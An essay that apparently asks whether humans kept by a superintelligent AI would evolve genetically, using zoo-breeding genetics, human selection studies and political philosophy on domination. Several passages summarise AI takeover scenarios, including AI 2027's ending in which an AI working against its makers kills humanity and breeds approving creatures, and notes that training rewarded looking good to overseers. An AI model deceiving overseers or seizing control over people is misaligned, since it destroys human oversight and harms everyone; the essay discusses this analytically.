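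In Robert's model, described earlier, an intermediate time in captivity is best. *The optimal timing of reintroducing captive populations into the wild* (Melstrom, Salau and Shanafelt, 2017) models ferrets and prairie dogs as predator and prey to find the release date that minimises the total cost of managing both. Depending on the costs and the biology, the best choice was either to release the ferrets immediately or to delay indefinitely, though early release was generally better.

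Their model does not include genetic adaptation. Adding it would make waiting more harmful and so strengthen the case for early release. But they also assume that managers release all the captive ferrets at once, and they represent disease only indirectly, for example through the death rate. The collapse at Meeteetse illustrates how much that simplification matters, because early release achieves little if plague kills the animals, whatever their genes.

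Programmes can also release some animals while continuing to breed others. In a simulation based on the pedigrees of real captive populations, releases worked best with the animals that had the fewest generations of captive ancestry. Those animals are valuable to the captive population for the same reason, so releasing them all speeds up adaptation to captivity in the animals that remain.

### Preserving diversity or preventing adaptation

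A large, well-mixed population preserves genetic diversity, but that diversity also allows more adaptation to captivity. Raising the effective population size from 50 to 500 cuts expected inbreeding from 18% to 2% over 20 generations, and from 63% to 10% over 100. The same increase adds only 9% to adaptation over 20 generations, as calculated earlier. For most zoo programmes, which will last far fewer than 100 generations, the extra adaptation is a small drawback compared with the reduction in inbreeding.

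Weakening selection would slow adaptation and also help preserve genetic diversity, because rapid adaptation itself removes diversity, as the fruit-fly DNA in *Widespread selective sweeps affecting microsatellites* indicated.

Splitting the population is the best compromise where there are enough animals for several viable groups. Otherwise, managers should usually prioritise diversity and accept somewhat more adaptation to captivity. Selection after release can make a rare variant common again if at least a few animals still carry it.

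## Whether a humanity kept for many generations would change genetically

People under a superintelligent keeper would change genetically, as captive animals do, if four conditions held:

1. They go on having children.
2. Some of them have more surviving children than others.
3. The differences in family size go along with heritable traits.
4. The traits that go with larger families are different from those that would do so without a keeper.

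Reproduction, unequal families and inheritance are enough to make any population evolve. The last condition decides whether the keeper is responsible for the change.

### Children, and how many

A keeper could stop human evolution by stopping reproduction, either by keeping the same people alive indefinitely and allowing no births or by storing embryos as Kew stores seeds. Longer lives would slow evolution even if births continued, because people could have children later. People who have children at an average age of 28 go through about 36 generations in a thousand years, while people who waited until 100 would go through ten.

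If births continue, families will almost certainly differ in size. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The women had 2.84 children on average and the men 2.73, but about 6% of the women and 10% of the men had none. Few children die in rich countries today, so most of the variation in the number of surviving children comes from how many children people have.

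A keeper could remove differences in the number of surviving children by ensuring that everyone had exactly two and that all of them lived. Equalizing family sizes only halved adaptation in captive fruit flies, because siblings still differed in survival. If every child survived and had two children, the only selection left would be among eggs, sperm and embryos.

### Traits that go with larger families

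Kong's team gave each Icelander a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants on a trait. The score used about 620,000 markers, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with years of schooling. Women whose score was one standard deviation above average had 0.084 fewer children, and men had 0.054 fewer. Early parenthood explained the whole difference, as the correlation disappeared when the researchers excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger.

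High scorers also had their children later. In a growing population this puts them at a further disadvantage, because other people's descendants start the next generation sooner. Kong and colleagues combined both effects in a formula for the average score:

change per year = b/(ac) − d × ln(a/2)/c²

Here a is the average number of children, b is the difference in that number per standard deviation of the score, c is the average age at childbirth, and d is the difference in that age. The result is −0.0013 for women and −0.0008 for men, which averages to a decline of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. When a is 2, the second term is zero, so in a population that a keeper held at a constant size, having children later would not in itself reduce a parent's genetic contribution to later generations.

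Icelanders born later had lower scores, by 0.018 standard deviations per decade. But high scorers live longer, so the oldest people in the sample had higher scores than their generation as a whole, which exaggerated the decline. Among people born since 1940, for whom this bias should be small, the decline was 0.012 standard deviations per decade, close to the formula's prediction.

The score explains less than 4% of the variation in schooling. Kong's team estimated that the full genetic component is falling by 0.028 standard deviations per decade, assuming that all the relevant genes together explain 30% of the variation and that the unmeasured ones affect family size in the same way. They checked the method with a weaker score, and the two scores' rates of decline differed by the predicted amount. That is a fair test, but going from 4% of the variation to 30% is a much larger extrapolation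 than the one they checked.

In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) tested 33 polygenic scores in Britain and found that 23 were associated with number of children. Scores that predict better health, longer schooling or higher earnings were generally associated with having fewer children, in both the participants' generation and their parents'. For a typical score, the association was about seven times as strong in the lowest income group as in the highest. The association tended to reverse among women who had their first child at 22 or later.

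Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this pattern with an economic model. People who can earn more can better afford children, but they also give up more income when they take time off to raise them. At low incomes, the second effect outweighs the first. A keeper who supplied everyone's needs would remove both effects, and much of the selection measured in Britain might then stop.

People would still differ in how much they want children. If that desire is partly heritable, a stronger desire should become more common wherever people can have as many children as they like. This might happen slowly, because the correlation between people's family size and their parents' was only 0.1 in the British data, and upbringing could account for some of that.

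Selection can also act in opposite directions in men and women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports this pattern for schooling, in line with earlier Nordic studies. Sons and daughters inherit most of the same genes, so the opposing pressures partly cancel out.

These studies show that heritable differences correlate with family size in modern populations. They are much less useful for predicting which differences would matter in captivity, because these correlations depend on jobs, schools and the age at which people become parents.

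### What heritability cannot predict

A trait's heritability depends on the population and its environment. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* reports that genetic differences mattered somewhat more for people who finished their education after the fall of Communism, as had also happened in Estonia. The Hungarian sample was too small to be conclusive. In a kept society without exams or careers, years of schooling might not exist as a trait.

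A keeper could also raise a trait's heritability without changing any genes, by making everyone's surroundings more alike. Suppose genes account for 30% of the variation in a trait and surroundings for the other 70%. If the keeper halved the variation due to surroundings, the genetic share would rise to 46%. The same selection differential would then produce a larger response, relative to the variation that remained.

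Parents' genes can affect a child's behaviour both through inheritance and through the home the parents provide. A polygenic score for schooling picks up some of both, so it can exaggerate the effect of the child's own genes. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui do not expect this to alter their estimates of which variants are spreading, but it makes the effect of the spread on people's behaviour harder to predict.

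The breeder's equation can underestimate genetic change. In Iceland, each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.045 fewer children for women and 0.006 more for men, an average selection differential of about −0.025 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, schooling should fall by about 0.008 standard deviations per generation. Kong's extrapolated figure for the full genetic component implies a fall five or six times as large. The variants seem to reduce family size in ways that do not depend on how much schooling people get, and Kong and colleagues suggest that a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification may be one reason. The antelope beside the zoo café illustrated the opposite error, a selection differential with no genetic change.

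### How people would evolve without a keeper

Human populations were already evolving, so the effect of a keeper is the difference between a kept population and an unkept one, both of them changing. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, examined DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. They looked for variants whose frequencies had moved steadily in one direction by more than migration and drift would explain. They found strong evidence of such selection at 479 places in the genome and estimated that there were more than 3,800 episodes of it. This selection accounts for only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies.

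Many of the clearest cases involve immunity. A variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years, probably because it protected people against some infection. Another variant, which makes tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies, rose to about 9% by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases became common. A keeper who eliminated infectious disease would end this kind of selection, so immune genes are among the most likely to differ between kept and unkept people.

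Akbari's team also calculated how polygenic scores had changed over ten thousand years. The score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations and the score for body fat fell by 1.0. Scores for performance on intelligence tests and for years of schooling rose by 0.7 and 0.6, mostly before 2,000 years ago. For most of that time nobody could read, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants linked to longer schooling today also tend to be linked to a lower risk of diabetes, and the researchers could not tell which trait selection had acted on.

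Similar claims have failed before, the best known being that there was selection for height in Europe. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* showed that the evidence for this mostly or entirely disappeared in better data. Akbari and colleagues found no significant trend in height after correcting for ancestry. Their results for schooling held up when they used variants identified in East Asians or by comparing members of the same family, which makes an ancestry error less likely.

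Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, took a more cautious approach with samples from five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals of selection on single variants. For traits that depend on many genes, their strongest result was stabilising selection on women's waist-to-hip ratio. Stabilising selection keeps a trait near its existing average. A kept population may also be under stabilising selection, and relaxing it would let people become more varied even if the average stayed the same.

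At Iceland's recent rate, the score for schooling would fall by ten standard deviations in ten thousand years. Akbari estimates that a similar score rose by 0.6 standard deviations over the past ten thousand years. The two scores are not identical, but a gap this large suggests that selection on such traits was either much weaker in the past or often changed direction.

A keeper who ended poverty and infectious disease would almost certainly change which traits are associated with larger families. But nobody can say how selection would otherwise have acted over the next few thousand years, so the size of the keeper's effect can't be determined without specifying an alternative to compare it with.

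### Whether humans domesticated themselves

Some researchers think humans have already gone through a kind of domestication without a keeper. The primatologist Richard Wrangham sets out the best-known version of this idea in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). People are much less prone than chimpanzees to violent outbursts, though they are very capable of planned violence. Wrangham argues that once our ancestors had language, weaker members of a group could conspire to kill a violent bully. Over thousands of generations, this would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men from the breeding population.

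Supporters of the hypothesis also cite changes in the human skull. Modern people have smaller faces and less prominent brows than earlier humans, and men's and women's skulls are more alike. Dogs and other domestic animals often have shorter faces than their wild relatives, so these changes might be by-products of selection for tameness.

The dispute over the Novosibirsk foxes has weakened this argument, and human faces could have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer, cooked food. Dor Shilton and colleagues objected in 2020 that humans may have evolved better control over their emotions instead of a milder temper. These possibilities are hard to test against each other because temperament leaves no fossils and no wild human population exists for comparison.

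The two definitions of domestication described earlier also exclude the human case, because both require two species. This is an objection to calling the process domestication, not to Wrangham's account of what happened. If the account is right, ordinary social life can select for temperament over a long period, and a keeper who punished violence by preventing the offender from having children would be continuing an old process. If it is wrong, the case for genetic change under a keeper loses a precedent, but its four conditions are unaffected.

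### How long a noticeable change would take

The table uses the breeder's equation to estimate roughly how long the average for a trait would take to shift by one standard deviation, assuming a generation length of 28 years and a heritability of 0.3. After a shift of that size, the average person would exceed about 84% of the original population in that trait.

| Selection differential (standard deviations) | Change per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
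|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 167 | 4,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 17 | 470 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 7 | 190 |

A differential of 0.02 is close to the Icelandic figure for schooling. It would also arise if the 1 in 140 people with the lowest values of a trait had no children and everyone else had the same number. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take about as long as has passed since the Egyptians built their first pyramid. A differential of 0.2 matches the antelope herd, in which a tenth of the animals never bred. A differential of 0.5 would require the lowest 30% to have no children.

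These calculations assume that selection never changes direction and that heritability stays the same. This is plausible for the strongest selection, which takes only seven generations. The 4,700-year figure is much less reliable, because it requires a very slight pressure to persist for 167 generations.

Genetic drift would matter only if the keeper preserved few people. After 100 generations, or 2,800 years, a population with an effective size of 50 would retain about 37% of its original genetic diversity, and one with an effective size of 500 would retain about 90%. In a population of billions, the loss would be negligible.

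In the smallest of these populations, chance could outweigh weak selection. With a heritability of 0.3 and an effective size of 50, drift would typically move a trait's average by about 0.6 standard deviations in 100 generations, in either direction, while selection with a differential of 0.02 standard deviations per generation would move it by just under 0.4. At an effective size of 500, drift would typically move it by 0.24 and selection by 0.57. The smaller population would also run out of genetic variation before weak selection could shift the average by a full standard deviation.

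### New mutations under a keeper's care

Good care could let harmful mutations build up in people, as it can in captive animals. In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), Michael Lynch applied this argument to modern medicine. A newborn has about 100 new mutations. Lynch assumed that at least 1% are harmful and that each of these lowers fitness by about 1%. If selection no longer removed them, fitness would fall by about 100 × 0.01 × 1%, or 1% per generation. He notes that a less conservative calculation gives 5%.

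Lynch compared this estimate with an experiment on mice whose mutation rate was almost seven times the human one. The mice's litters shrank by 3.35% per generation over 20 generations, which would scale to about 0.5% at the human rate. But most of the decline occurred in the first six generations, so the experiment does not establish a steady rate.

The philosopher Maxwell, in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, replies that Lynch judges today's people by how fit they would be in a past environment. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but with insulin and glucose monitors, people who have it can raise families almost as often as anyone else. A variant that contributes to diabetes may therefore spread without lowering fitness in the environment people now live in. Maxwell also objects that the mouse experiment raised the mutation rate and did not test relaxed selection. This objection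 seems weaker, because Lynch used the mice to estimate how much harm mutations do, and the experimenters bred each line from a single pair of siblings so that selection would have little effect.

Lynch's own figures show how much the choice of environment matters. If each person gains one harmful mutation per generation, and each mutation lowers fitness by 1%, selection balances mutation when the average person carries 100. Suppose a keeper's medicine then cuts the harm from each mutation by 90%. After 100 generations, the average person would carry about 186. If the care then stopped, fitness would be about 58% lower than before it began. While the care continued, the extra mutations would lower fitness by only about 8%, and fitness would still be well above its original level.

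The number of mutations would eventually approach 1,000 per person, and their combined harm would then be as great as before the keeper arrived. Lynch calculates that it would take about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years, to get halfway there. Maxwell argues that a problem so distant is no reason to call the medicine futile. He is also wary of what people might conclude from the argument, because the geneticist Hermann Muller made a similar one in 1950 and concluded that people should control who reproduces, which Lynch does not recommend.

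Measurements are scarce. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* (2018) argues that most warnings about the build-up of harmful mutations rest on rough calculations and ignore two things that work against it: the loss of unhealthy embryos before birth and the decline of inbreeding. According to the paper, no known study had checked whether successive generations of the same population carry more harmful mutations.

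A superintelligent keeper might also be able to prevent harmful mutations from building up. Lynch shows that screening even a fifth of a population can make a major disease variant rare within about 11 generations, but he thinks most harmful mutations have effects too small for anyone to identify. A keeper with everyone's genome and medical history could probably identify many more. It could then help parents avoid passing them on, although this would be deliberate selection, with its own risks.

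### AI as part of the environment

An AI could influence human evolution without controlling anyone's breeding. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compared this with the early domestication of dogs. His summary, published in Daily Maverick as *Smaller brains?*, describes how people chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves around their camps without planning to create a new animal. AI might select among people unintentionally too.

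Brooks considers several possibilities. If machines remember facts and social debts for us, human brains might become smaller, which would make birth safer. If social media takes time away from friendships and relationships, people who can resist it might have more children. Artificial companions might make later generations more solitary, or more suspicious of anyone they meet through a screen.

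Brooks stresses that these are speculations. The suggestion about brains relies partly on the claim that they have already shrunk in recent millennia, as people came to rely less on memory and more on writing and shared knowledge. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on the variants that affect brain volume. This does not rule out smaller brains, but it is no evidence of a genetic trend that AI might continue.

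In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, also evolutionary biologists, raise the more radical possibility that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. Something similar happened when one ancient microbe came to live inside another and their descendants became the complex cells of animals and plants. The inner microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its own genes.

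Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways humans could change genetically. In the first, long-lasting AI systems do not reproduce but change which people have the most children. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve in partnership with humans. In the third, children receive AI systems derived from their parents', so each family passes on a combination of genes and software. If some combinations left more descendants than others, selection could act on each combination as a unit. Rainey warns that humans might then end up like the mitochondrion, which descends from free-living bacteria but can no longer live independently of its host cell.

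A single keeper of all humanity would fit the first description best. Rainey mentions an extreme case in which institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. He says that even then only the humans would be reproducing, so no new kind of individual would exist. If everyone had the same keeper, selection would also have no variety among human–AI combinations to act on. Rainey's argument therefore adds little to the case that humans would merge with a single keeper, but it supports the simpler claim that a lasting AI system could become part of the environment that selects among people.

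### Whether culture would change faster

The most common objection is that culture changes people much faster than genes do. Kong and colleagues calculate that the decline in the full genetic component of schooling might lower average scores on intelligence tests by 0.3 points per decade. Between 1932 and 1978, scores rose ten times as fast, by about 3 points per decade, probably because of better social and economic conditions. Kári Stefánsson, one of the study's senior authors, said that better education would presumably keep raising the general level of education, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Education genes linked to lower fertility are declining*. Brooks also expects the genetic effects of AI to be small compared with its effects on culture and on people's lives, according to SciTechDaily.

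This is a good reason not to expect genes to explain much of how kept people would differ from us after a century or two. It is a weaker reason to expect no genetic change, because better surroundings can hide a genetic decline while gene frequencies keep shifting. At 0.3 points per decade, the hidden decline would reach 30 points in a thousand years, about twice the rise between 1932 and 1978.

Culture can also change the direction of selection. Rainey notes that new tools and practices can transform the conditions a population faces within a few generations. Kong's team thinks the trend in Iceland could weaken or reverse in a different society. If the traits that go with large families change every century, weak pressures will largely cancel out, and the change could take far longer than the 4,700 years in the table.

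A keeper trying to preserve humanity might remove this protection by preventing most of the wars, new technologies, epidemics and economic upheavals that have repeatedly changed the conditions in which people raise children. Even if selection were then no stronger than in twentieth-century Iceland, it could produce a large change if it acted in the same direction for thousands of years.

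## What a superintelligent keeper might select for, and whether it would matter

How a kept humanity would change depends on the keeper's aims, which could be those of a breeder, a landlord or a conservator. A breeder changes people on purpose, by choosing who has children or by editing genes. A landlord wants something else, such as quiet or low costs, and changes people by accident through how it allots housing or permission to have children. A conservator tries to keep people as they were.

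| Keeper | What it must value | What it must be able to do | Likely genetic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder | Some trait in people, or in creatures like them | Control births or edit genomes, and know which variants matter | Fast, in a direction it chooses |
| Landlord | Something that people's behaviour affects | Control things that influence family size | Slow, in a direction nobody chose |
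| Conservator | Humanity as it was at some date | Measure genetic change and reverse it | Little, as long as it keeps correcting |

### Whether an AI would keep people at all

Each of these keepers must also want people around. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers had control, humans might never get it back. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he added. The philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023).

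Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people would probably not be that lucky. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they point out that the horse population has fallen by more than 80% since its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were useful, and others had owners who loved them. If people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left. A superintelligence could probably find a better substitute for anything it wanted from humans, so humans would survive only if it cared about them in particular.

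This is a good argument against expecting an AI to keep people because they are useful, but it is weaker against the possibility that an AI might care about them. Humans spend a little on protecting animals that do nothing for them, and an AI trained largely on human writing might acquire a similar concern. In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this concern probably wouldn't survive once the AI began to reflect on its values and modify itself. Nobody has observed a superintelligence doing this, so the question is open.

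The Mercatus Center at George Mason University published the opposite forecast in *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*. It argues that large differences in intelligence usually lead to submission or parasitism and rarely to annihilation, and that people are more likely to be domesticated, as wolves were. But wolves are an awkward example, because people turned some of them into dogs and exterminated the rest across much of their range.

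### The breeder

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. They compare it to human conservationists, who value nature but might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the chance. A wish to preserve something is only one preference among many, and the others affect what gets preserved. In one of their examples, an AI lets humanity grow and change but steers the change to suit its own odd preferences. They offer these cases as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

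*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario, describes altered humans in "race", one of its two endings. A company keeps using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4's successors take control, kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and use drones to kill the survivors. The last paragraph describes "bioengineered human-like creatures (to humans what corgis are to wolves)" that sit in office-like surroundings all day, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The original humans exist only as genomes and brain scans in a memory bank.

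This story is about replacement more than captivity, because the AI kills the humans and engineers something else, whereas corgis descend from wolves through an unbroken line of living animals. Still, the creatures' job is a plausible guess about what a breeder might want. Training in the story rewards the AIs for looking good to human overseers, and an AI left with a drive for approval might prefer creatures that always approve to real people, who don't. More generally, a breeder might select for whatever its training had taught it to seek from people. The scenario is presented as one of many possible futures, and humans stay in control in its other ending.

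A breeder using ordinary selection could change a human trait quickly. If it let the same fraction of people breed as the Novosibirsk team did with foxes, and the trait was as heritable as the foxes' tameness, the average could shift by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or three standard deviations in 140 years.

It could achieve the same rate without refusing anyone children. Suppose each couple produced ten embryos for every child they wanted, and the keeper chose the embryo with the best genes for some trait. About half of the additive genetic variation lies within families, so with a heritability of 0.3 the gain per generation would be

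1.54 × √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations.

The best of ten typically lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average. The calculation assumes the keeper can read every relevant variant. If it could account for only a quarter of the additive variation, the gain would be half as large. Equalizing family sizes slows adaptation in captive animals, but it would do nothing to prevent this kind of selection.

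### The landlord

A landlord can select among people without having any view about their genes. So could the long-lasting AI systems that Rainey describes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, because people would communicate and make decisions through them. AI systems already influence how people choose their partners, according to heise online's *Research*, which reports on Rainey's work with Hochberg. New pairings alone would not make any genetic variant more common, but they would if some kinds of couple had more children than others.

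Suppose a landlord gives the roomiest homes to people who rarely complain, because complaints take effort to handle. As a result, the quarter of the population who complain most have 1.5 children on average and everyone else has just under 2.2, so the population stays stable. If the tendency to complain follows a bell curve, the selection differential is about 0.11 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the average tendency would fall by one standard deviation in roughly 900 years.

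The keeper might never notice this selection. If it judged its housing by the number of complaints, it would see steady improvement, much as adaptation to captivity looks like good husbandry in breeding records. But bad homes might cause people both to complain and to have fewer children, in which case there might be no genetic change, as with the antelope beside the zoo café.

In the Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) describes a gentler process that could easily be mistaken for this one. He begins with his dogs, which have good food, healthcare and company without working for them. Their wolf ancestors came close to human campfires for warmth and scraps, and Jones asks where the campfires of AI are. In what he calls a "Dog AI Life", machines order the groceries, detect illness before symptoms appear and arrange people's social lives.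 In a "Cat AI Life", people can refuse help and walk away. In a "Fish AI Life", people live in a completely engineered world that is healthy only until something breaks.

Jones is concerned with habits and dependence. Most of what he describes is what biologists call taming in animals, which doesn't change their genes. Someone who has never bought their own groceries can learn to. Jones's proposed remedy, "re-wilding", is also a change in how people live, with fewer interventions by machines and more room for choices that are inefficient or hard to predict.

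Comfort would cause genetic change only if it affected some people's family size more than others', and the direction is hard to guess. If comfort left people with more time and energy for children, those who accepted it most readily might have larger families. But if people preferred machines' company and entertainment to raising children, the next generation would come disproportionately from those who resisted, and a keeper that wanted docile people could end up with stubborn ones.

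### The conservator

A conservator first has to decide what to conserve. It could try to preserve the frequency of every gene variant, the averages of certain traits, or a way of life, and these aims conflict. Preserving every variant would mean preserving those that cause cystic fibrosis. If better food was making people taller, preserving average height might require genetic change.

A conservator also has to choose which date's gene frequencies to preserve. If one had fixed the frequencies in Europe and the Near East more than 4,000 years ago, the coeliac variant that has since become common there would have stayed rare. Fewer people would have coeliac disease today, but earlier generations would have lacked whatever protection the variant gave them. Neither the frequencies of that time nor today's are obviously the right ones to preserve.

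In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a civilisation locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian", and ask readers to imagine a world whose morality had frozen thousands of years ago. Their objection counts against the idea that staying the same is valuable in itself. It does not apply directly to genes, because a conservator could hold gene frequencies steady while people changed their laws and beliefs as they liked. Preserving today's genes might still be worthwhile for another reason, such as keeping people's options open.

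Preventing all genetic change would also be intrusive. Even if every couple had the same number of children, selection could continue among embryos, and chance would still change some allele frequencies. A conservator would have to decide which embryos developed in every generation, interfering with reproduction about as much as a breeder who is trying to change the population.

### How a keeper would differ from a zoo

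Most zoo populations begin with a few captured animals. A superintelligence could take charge of all eight billion or so living people without a capture or a bottleneck. But if it kept only some people, its choice of founders could cause the largest genetic change of all. Suppose it kept the 10,000 most agreeable people, one in every 800,000. If agreeableness followed a bell curve even at that extreme, they would average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.3, their children would be about 1.5 standard deviations more agreeable than people are today, which is more than the nervous antelope change in twenty generations.

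Zoos also adapt their animals partly because they can't avoid it. They have too little space, few frozen cells and pairs that refuse to mate. A superintelligence could store everyone's genome and use stored embryos in place of the wild breeders that hatcheries bring in. It would need few of them, according to the formula for wild breeders, R/m. With a selection differential of 0.02 standard deviations, close to the Icelandic figure for schooling, and a heritability of 0.3, the response R is 0.006 per generation. If one parent in twenty came from an embryo stored at the beginning (m = 0.05), the average would settle only 0.12 standard deviations from where it started.

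Large genetic changes under such a keeper would therefore result from its choice or its neglect. Neglect would not have to mean indifference to people, because preventing change requires some control over births. A keeper that left decisions about having children to parents would have to accept that the population would evolve.

Conservation programmes usually plan to release their animals, so a trait that lowers survival in the wild is a problem even if it does no harm in the zoo. A keeper of humanity may have no such plan. People might have no environment except the one the keeper provides, like a species that has permanently lost its habitat, and then poor fitness outside that environment would matter only if captivity ended.

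It is also unclear what "the wild" would be for humans. People have lived in environments of their own making for thousands of years, so the relevant test would be whether they could run a society without the keeper. That ability depends only partly on genes. Someone with the same genes as a farmer could still starve on a farm if machines had always supplied the food. A kept population could lose most of its practical knowledge in two or three generations, long before selection had changed its genes much. But people can write things down, so they have a better chance of recovering lost skills than golden lion tamarins do.

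Writing also lets people track genetic changes in their own population, which zoo animals can't do. People could measure their gene frequencies, compare them with old records and object. This would be a safeguard against a keeper that hadn't noticed the change and was willing to listen, but it would do little against one that bred people deliberately and controlled the records.

### Independence and valued traits

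The value of independence depends partly on how reliable the keeper is. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in each generation, it would have an almost 10% chance of failing at some point in 100 generations. Relying on medicine would make a failure more harmful. In the calculation based on Lynch's figures, 100 generations of very good care made little difference to people's fitness while the care lasted, but left them far worse off if it stopped.

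People already depend on farms, power stations and hospitals that few of them could rebuild, but many people run these, and no one of them can withdraw everything at once. Depending on a single keeper would be riskier, even if that keeper were kinder and more competent than any human institution.

Traits can also be worth having for their own sake. In *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks suggests that over many generations evolution could diminish friendship, intimacy, communication, trust and intelligence, because AI engages these traits most. He is speculating, and greater engagement could strengthen a trait instead. Selection might favour good judgement if people had to tell whether a charming machine was deceiving them.

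Some of the changes that captivity favours look like improvements. Helen King's rats became better mothers, and the tame foxes in Novosibirsk had much lower stress hormone levels than their relatives. Few people would object if violent tempers humanely became rarer, so not every departure from present-day humans should count as a loss.

Contentment is a harder case because dissatisfaction is unpleasant but useful. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves badly, since they can't feel a hot stove burning their hand. Dissatisfaction can protect a society in a similar way, by leading people to leave bad jobs, demand better laws and notice when somebody is cheating them. If a landlord's housing rules made people easier to please, each generation might be happier day to day than the last, but worse at finding out what was wrong.

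Selecting against signs of distress can also have harmful effects that nobody expects. Lacy's team found that the mice they had bred to flip less also reproduced less. A superintelligence would presumably know much more about people than Lacy's team knew about mice, but the landlord isn't looking for such effects.

### Power without consent

Sparrow thinks that being a pet would be bad even if the owner were kind and the pet never changed. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defends the republican view that freedom is the absence of domination. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. Democratic laws can avoid being arbitrary because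 citizens can challenge them and remove the government.

On a rival view, called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want. People whose powerful keeper leaves them alone are free on this view but not on Pettit's, because they do as they like only while the keeper lets them.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would avoid this charge only if it could not act against people's interests. In his view, an AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. An AI that merely carried out people's decisions would leave them free only if they could stop it when they disagreed, and a superintelligence is usually assumed to be able to defeat any such attempt. Even if its makers guaranteed that it would never want to act against humanity, it would still dominate people, because it could act against them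 if it wanted to. Sparrow doubts that anybody could build an AI without that ability, and warns that fixing an AI's motives might lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

The disagreement depends on the difference between an AI that would never harm people and one that could never harm them. If an AI's design rules out any wish to harm people, saying that it could if it wanted to adds little except that it is strong. Sparrow acknowledges that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. His argument is much more convincing when people cannot check their keeper's motives, and a captive population probably could not.

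The argument applies to all three keepers even before any gene has changed in frequency. A conservator might dominate people more than a landlord does, since it has to control births. Breeders and conservators that overruled parents would also make people less free on the negative view. Keeping humanity genetically unchanged would therefore not help solve the problem Sparrow identifies, and might make it worse.

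Genetic change could still deepen the domination. Sparrow says citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. If people became too placid to resist, or too frail to live without the keeper's medicine, they would lose that check even if the keeper later became weak enough to defeat.

Selection could also make domination harder to detect. Pettit's "eyeball test" for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. The test works if people usually know where they stand. Sparrow expects that humans would pander to a superintelligence, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. If the keeper let the best panderers have more children, later generations might please it without effort or fear. They would pass the eyeball test even though the keeper had as much power over them as before.

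Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Domination can be a serious wrong and still be better than extinction, so most people would probably agree if the alternative were the mass killing in *AI 2027*.

### Humans have always evolved

One objection is that there is nothing to regret, because people would have changed anyway. Selection has been altering human immunity, skin colour and body fat for thousands of years without anyone choosing it. There is also no reason to expect natural selection to give people the traits they value. It favours whatever leads to more descendants, and it has left humans with difficult births and bad backs.

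Rainey and Hochberg's work suggests a more ambitious version of the objection. According to a press release about their paper on idw, a German science news service, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. A human body, for example, could not exist if each of its cells still reproduced independently. But people, unlike muscle cells, have plans that a larger organisation could frustrate, so it could be stable and complex and still be bad for them.

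The objection refutes the claim that genetic change is a loss in itself, but it is weaker against the complaint about control. A ruler who kills people by withholding water wrongs them, even though a drought that killed as many would wrong no one. Similarly, a keeper that chose to cause a harmful change it could have prevented would be responsible for it in a way that natural selection is not.

### Descendants who would not otherwise exist

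Another objection is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the landlord had handed out homes by lottery, people would have met other partners and conceived at other times, and within a few generations almost none of the same individuals would have been born. A contented descendant therefore can't complain that the housing rules made her worse off, because without them she would never have existed.

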